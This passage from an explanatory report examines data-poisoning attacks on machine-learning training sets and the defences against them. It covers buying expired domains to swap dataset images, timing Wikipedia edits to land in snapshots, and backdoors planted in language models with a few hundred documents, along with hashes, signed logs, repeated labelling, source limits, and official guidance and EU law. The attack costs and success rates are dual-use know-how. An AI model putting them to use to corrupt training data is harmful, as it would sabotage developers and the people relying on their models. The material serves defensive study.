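| PubFig, 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| CC-3M, 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M, 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M, 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en, 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but newer ones are so much larger that the same money buys control of more pictures. By these figures, $1,000 would have bought control of about 190 pictures in PubFig and about 750,000 in COYO-700M. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures. COYO-700M was already exposed on the day of its release, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to collect.

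Someone who buys a domain controls the pictures on it but not their captions in the dataset. To make a model call a frog a truck, the attacker therefore needs picture addresses whose captions already mention trucks. Carlini and colleagues simulated this attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, that had suitable captions and were on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. The trained model then gave the target picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. They tried only ten classes, so the figure is rough, but it shows that an attacker doesn't need to control the captions.

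### Editing a page just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live site, so people who train models on it use official snapshots. When Carlini and colleagues studied these snapshots in 2022, English Wikipedia made one on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit present when a snapshot copies the page stays in that snapshot permanently.

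The software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, published the starting time. If the software reached an article 5 hours and 20 minutes into one snapshot, it would probably reach it at about the same point in the next. Carlini and colleagues could predict when most articles would be copied to within about 30 minutes. In 18 months of edits, they also found that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour.

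An attacker's edit can still miss the snapshot if it comes after the software has copied the article, or so early that somebody reverts it first. Under cautious assumptions about both, Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of well-timed edits would end up in the snapshot. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other partners, gives this figure as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison. But reaching that share would mean editing nearly every article, and Wikipedia would probably block the attacker long before then. An attacker targeting a single article would have about a one-in-fifteen chance per attempt and could try again at the next snapshot.

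The estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of them were higher than the estimate for English. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when an article will be copied.

### What maintainers have changed

Six of the datasets now come with content hashes, which are short codes calculated from each file. Any change to a file changes its hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. Someone who downloads a picture can calculate its hash and discard the picture if the hash doesn't match the one in the dataset's list. Carlini and colleagues also added this check as an option to the most popular download program.

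Datasets and download tools have only partly adopted hash checks. The face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but nearly all the programs people used to download them did not check the hashes. COYO-700M uses a looser kind of hash that an attacker can get around. Three large datasets came out without hashes even after the paper's first release had made the attack public.

Wikimedia acknowledged the timing problem before the paper came out, but it is unclear whether the attack has become harder. By August 2026, *Wikimedia Downloads* directed users to a new export in place of the old one and offered monthly snapshots. The engineers' task page on Wikimedia Phabricator, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, gives reliable service as the reason for the new system. Neither page mentions copying articles in random order or waiting for editors to review recent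 changes, the two defences Carlini and colleagues recommended.

### Hashes, fixed copies and signed records

Content hashes block the expired-domain attack completely, provided the maintainer calculated them before the attacker replaced the picture and the user checks them. But websites often resize or re-encode pictures for harmless reasons, which also changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the pictures still available.

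A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of the pictures, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to pass it. Maintainers could instead distribute a fixed copy of the pictures, which avoids losing pictures but brings back the storage and copyright problems. A fixed copy also preserves any poison present when it was made, as with the Wikipedia snapshots.

A hash has to cover both the picture and its label to reveal changes to either. LAION-5B's hashes at first covered only the web address and caption, so an attacker could replace the picture without changing the hash. If the hash covered only the picture, an attacker who could edit the dataset's list of pictures and labels could flip a label unnoticed.

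Someone who can edit the list can also replace the hashes. To guard against this, the maintainer signs the list with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The NSA recommends signing the original data, having each person sign the changes they make, and storing every altered example as a new entry in a log that nobody can rewrite. Engineers should check the database's certificate before each training run, and if the check fails, they should stop and audit the whole database.

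Such a log would help with the labelling rule that somebody reversed by changing one word. An engineer could see who changed the rule and when, restore the old version and recompute the labels. The log would not stop an authorised person from signing a harmful change, and an attacker who steals a key can sign changes in its owner's name. Keeping every old version takes storage, and the NSA accepts that organisations may need to delete old material.

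### Provenance and truth

Provenance shows where an example came from and whether it has changed since, but not whether its label is right. If a dishonest annotator labels a truck "car" and signs the label, the record will correctly show who added the wrong label. Similarly, the NSA says that content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin and edits, help establish whether a file is authentic but can't show whether its content is true.

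A correct provenance record and an honest reviewer may not be enough to prevent poisoning. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) examines PDFs whose visible text differs from the text that software extracts. A reviewer could label the visible page correctly while the classifier trained on different words. Checking the file's hash would not reveal the mismatch, because the reviewer and the classifier have the same file. Many of the PDF readers and language-model services tested were vulnerable, and the defences reduced the problem with fairly little overhead but did not eliminate it. It would be safer for reviewers to label the extracted text.

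### Repeated labelling

Suppose three annotators label every example as one of two classes, and each independently makes a mistake 10% of the time. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong or all three are:

$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=0.028.$$

Taking the majority vote of three independent labels reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. The third label is needed only when the first two disagree, which happens 18% of the time, so the average is 2.18 labels per example. At ten seconds per label, labelling 50,000 examples would take about 303 hours, compared with 139 hours for one label each.

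The improvement depends on the labellers making independent mistakes. If some memos look so much like letters that everybody mislabels them, a third opinion won't help. If all three labellers always make the same mistakes, the error rate stays at 10%.

Dishonest annotators do more harm. If one of the three always gives the wrong label to a chosen example, the majority is wrong whenever either of the others makes a mistake, which is 19% of the time. If two agree on the wrong label, the majority is always wrong.

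Assigning examples at random makes such agreement harder to arrange. Suppose an attacker runs 10% of the accounts. With one label per example, those accounts would label about 5,000 of 50,000 examples. With three labels per example, they would supply at least two of the three on only 2.8% of examples, or 1,400. That is still more than the 1,000 flips the FLIP backdoor used on CIFAR-10, though this attacker couldn't choose which examples those were.

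Repeated labelling does nothing against clean-label poison, because all three annotators will correctly label the altered picture "dog".

### Knowing who the annotators are

Checking annotators' identities makes it harder for one person to run several accounts. Storing the annotator's identity with each label also lets the defender find and recheck everything that a dishonest annotator labelled. These practices add administrative work and reduce annotators' privacy, and an attacker can get around the identity check by recruiting other people or buying established accounts.

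Companies can also test annotators by mixing examples with verified labels into their work. This catches careless people more easily than careful attackers. On 50 verified examples, an honest annotator with a 10% error rate gets about five wrong. An attacker who flips 1% of labels and is otherwise accurate gets an average of 0.5 wrong, so they look like one of the best annotators.

Choosing the verified examples evenly from all the classes makes it easier to catch an annotator who mislabels one class. If trucks make up 2.7% of the data, 50 random examples contain only one or two on average. An annotator who relabels every truck as a car would then make only one or two mistakes, but would make ten in a test with ten trucks. Even sampling won't catch someone who relabels only the red trucks, unless the test happens to include some.

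### Limits on each source

Limiting how many examples may come from one user or website forces an attacker to control more users or websites. With a limit of ten pictures per domain, replacing the 1,000 pictures in the LAION-400M simulation would take at least 100 domains. The limit would also exclude most pictures from large, legitimate photo sites. Someone who can easily create accounts will get around a per-user limit, so it works best with identity checks.

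The limit should apply to each class separately. If no source may supply more than 1% of a 10,000-example dataset, one source can still supply 100 examples, which could be 40% of a rare class of 250.

A percentage limit on each source can also be too generous for large datasets. Under a 0.01% limit, one source could supply 100,000 of a billion documents, but Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in language models with only 250. A fixed maximum number of documents per source would probably be safer against a rare trigger, because adding clean data does little to counteract it.

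For data from the open web, Carlini and colleagues suggest, and the NSA also recommends, accepting a picture and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to post the pair on many sites or buy many domains. This rule would probably exclude a disproportionate share of pictures of rare subjects, since a picture of an unusual insect may exist on only one site.

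### Waiting before using new data

Delaying a dataset snapshot gives people time to notice bad data. Carlini and colleagues estimated that editors reverse half of the vandalism on English Wikipedia within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a snapshot held for a day and updated with those reversals would contain only 10% of the vandalism. Its maintainers should apply only reversals by trusted editors, since an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete good material.

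Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would work about as well, because the attacker wouldn't know when the software would copy a given article. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so a single bad edit would be on the page when the software copied it only about 10% of the time. An attacker who restored the edit from new accounts would have a better chance.

These projections come from edits that editors eventually reversed, so they don't cover poison that nobody notices. Editors may easily miss a subtle change to an obscure article and would have no reason to remove a correctly labelled picture with a faint trigger.

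Waiting also means training on older data. That matters little for pictures of dogs but a lot for malware and spam, where the newest examples are often the most important to train on.

### Testing every class, and withdrawing a source

A trusted test set can reveal some of the damage from poisoning before anyone uses the classifier, though it doesn't prevent the poisoning. It should come from a different source and different annotators than the training data, because otherwise the same attacker might mislabel both. With 100 verified examples per class, a measured accuracy of 90% for a class is usually within six percentage points of the true figure. A test set for 20 classes would need 2,000 examples, which take less than six hours to label at ten seconds each.

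Far fewer verified examples are enough to detect a severe failure. In the traffic-sound study, the poisoned network mistook nearly every truck for a car, so ten verified trucks would have shown a serious problem with that class. But per-class results can reveal a backdoor only if the test includes the trigger, and an attack on a single input only if the test includes that input.

When engineers learn that a source is bad, they need to be able to remove everything that came from it and retrain. Searching for the bad content may not work. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined Poison Fountain, a service that supplies corrupted documents and generates new ones for every request. Among 2,000 of its documents, every error the researchers confirmed by hand appeared exactly once. The repeated text was clean material, such as software licences, so searching for it would flag unpoisoned documents.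 The researchers had to use records of what crawlers had visited instead.

Retraining from scratch can take a lot of computing time, but partition voting reduces it if engineers put all the data from one source into the same partition. They then have to retrain only one classifier, which would have taken about 20 seconds in Levine and Feizi's largest CIFAR-10 test.

Removing the source's files may not be enough. If engineers used them to train an encoder, write pseudo-labels or filter other data, some of the poison's effect remains. Withdrawing a source completely therefore requires a record of each intermediate model's training data.

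The table compares the practices.

| Practice | What it does against an attack | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content hashes | Block changes to files after publication | Lose files with harmless changes | Poison already there at publication |
| Fixed snapshots | Give every user the same files | Storage, copyright and privacy problems | Poison in the original copy |
| Signed change records | Expose unauthorised changes | Managing keys and storing old versions | Bad changes by authorised people |
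| Annotator identity and history | Make it hard to run many accounts | Administration and loss of privacy | Recruited helpers and careful attackers |
| Three labels per example | Outvote independent mistakes | 2.2 to 3 times the labelling | Collusion and clean-label poison |
| Limits on each source | Make large attacks need more accounts or domains | Lose good data from large sources | Attackers with many sources |
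| Delay before use | Lets people remove visible vandalism | Older training data | Poison that nobody notices |
| Trusted test set, scored by class | Reveals damage to a whole class | Verified examples of every class | Unknown triggers and single targets |
| Withdrawing a source | Removes poison after discovery | Detailed records and retraining | Sources that nobody suspects |

### Curation that makes poisoning worse

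Engineers often filter web pictures with a model such as CLIP, which scores how well each picture matches its caption, and keep the pairs with the highest scores. If the filtering model has a backdoor, it can give poisoned pairs high scores.

Suppose 10,000 of 10 million image-caption pairs (0.1%) are poisoned. A filter without a backdoor that keeps 30% of all pairs might remove most of the poison, because the poisoned captions don't match their pictures. A filter with a matching backdoor could give every poisoned pair a high score. If it keeps all 10,000 of them and 30% of the clean pairs, the poison share rises to 0.33% without the attacker adding any more poison, because the filter has removed 70% of the clean pairs that might have counteracted it.

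A filter can also increase the share of poisoned data even if the filter itself hasn't been poisoned. When Zeng and colleagues tried to select clean images from a dataset with flipped labels, a loss-based method did worse than random selection.

Training the filter on data that attackers couldn't have touched would reduce the risk, but such data is scarce. The prototype audit that worked well on CIFAR-10 relied on DINOv2, which was itself trained on web images. It makes sense to check by hand samples of both what the filter keeps and what it rejects. Under the 3/p rule, if 0.33% of pairs are poisoned, finding one takes about 900 random checks.

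### What official guidance recommends

The joint guidance, published on 22 May 2025, is not legally binding. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure among the guidance's intended readers. Besides signatures and hashes, NSA recommends that dataset maintainers regularly re-download the listed files to check for changes, and that users ask suppliers to certify that their data contains no known poison. Organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data should avoid it for now.

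The experiments give less support to two other parts of the guidance. NSA suggests adding clean examples until they outnumber a small number of poisoned ones. This can work for flipped labels, but it did little against backdoors with rare triggers, and in one experiment it strengthened the backdoor. NSA also says that sudden, large changes in a system's performance are more likely to come from an attack than gradual ones. That may be true of indiscriminate attacks, but targeted attacks and backdoors often leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, and an attacker can add poison gradually.

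The NSA calls filtering poisoned data out of web-scale datasets a best-effort task and says that prescribing exact methods is not yet practical.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025) sets out common terms for attacks and defences, so that an engineer and an auditor can mean the same thing by "targeted poisoning". It doesn't create legal duties or certify that a dataset is safe.

### What EU law will require

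Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act, the two that bear most directly on poisoned training data, apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An ordinary spam filter probably wouldn't be covered.

Article 10 covers training, validation and test data. Providers must manage how they collect, label and clean the data, and must take account of where it came from. The data must also be as free of errors as possible for its intended purpose. Article 15 covers accuracy and security, and names data poisoning. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. Neither article requires hashes or specifies how many people should label each example.

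Neither article applies to these systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements because the technical standards were late and some countries had not set up enforcement authorities. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of products covered by existing EU safety law, such as medical devices.

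Some systems may avoid part of the requirements even then. If a product-safety law already gives equal or better protection, the European Commission can limit the overlapping duties, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. A model already on the market by the relevant date can also stay on sale under the old rules until its design changes significantly.

### How good the records are

Records for large web datasets are often too thin to investigate a past attack. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought expired domains to poison a dataset. For CC-3M, they could compare current pictures with the originals, and they found one domain whose owner and pictures had both changed, but it only showed advertisements. For LAION-400M, they had only numerical summaries of the original pictures. By this measure, about 183 million of its 408 million pictures had changed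 by August 2022. They checked only a few thousand of the 4.2 million affected domains and found nothing malicious.

Even a complete list of image addresses and captions doesn't show who uploaded a picture, who wrote the caption or who owned the domain at the time. Without those details, a defender can't limit each person's contributions or remove all of one person's.

There is also little direct evidence on how much most of these practices help. The protection that hashes give follows from how they work, and the CC-3M comparison measured their drawbacks. The Wikipedia figures are projections because Carlini and colleagues, for ethical reasons, made no malicious edits. The estimates for repeated labelling and source limits are calculated from assumed error rates and numbers of accounts. A better test would be to have people try to poison two data collections that differ only in whether they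 use a given practice, then compare the classifiers trained on each.
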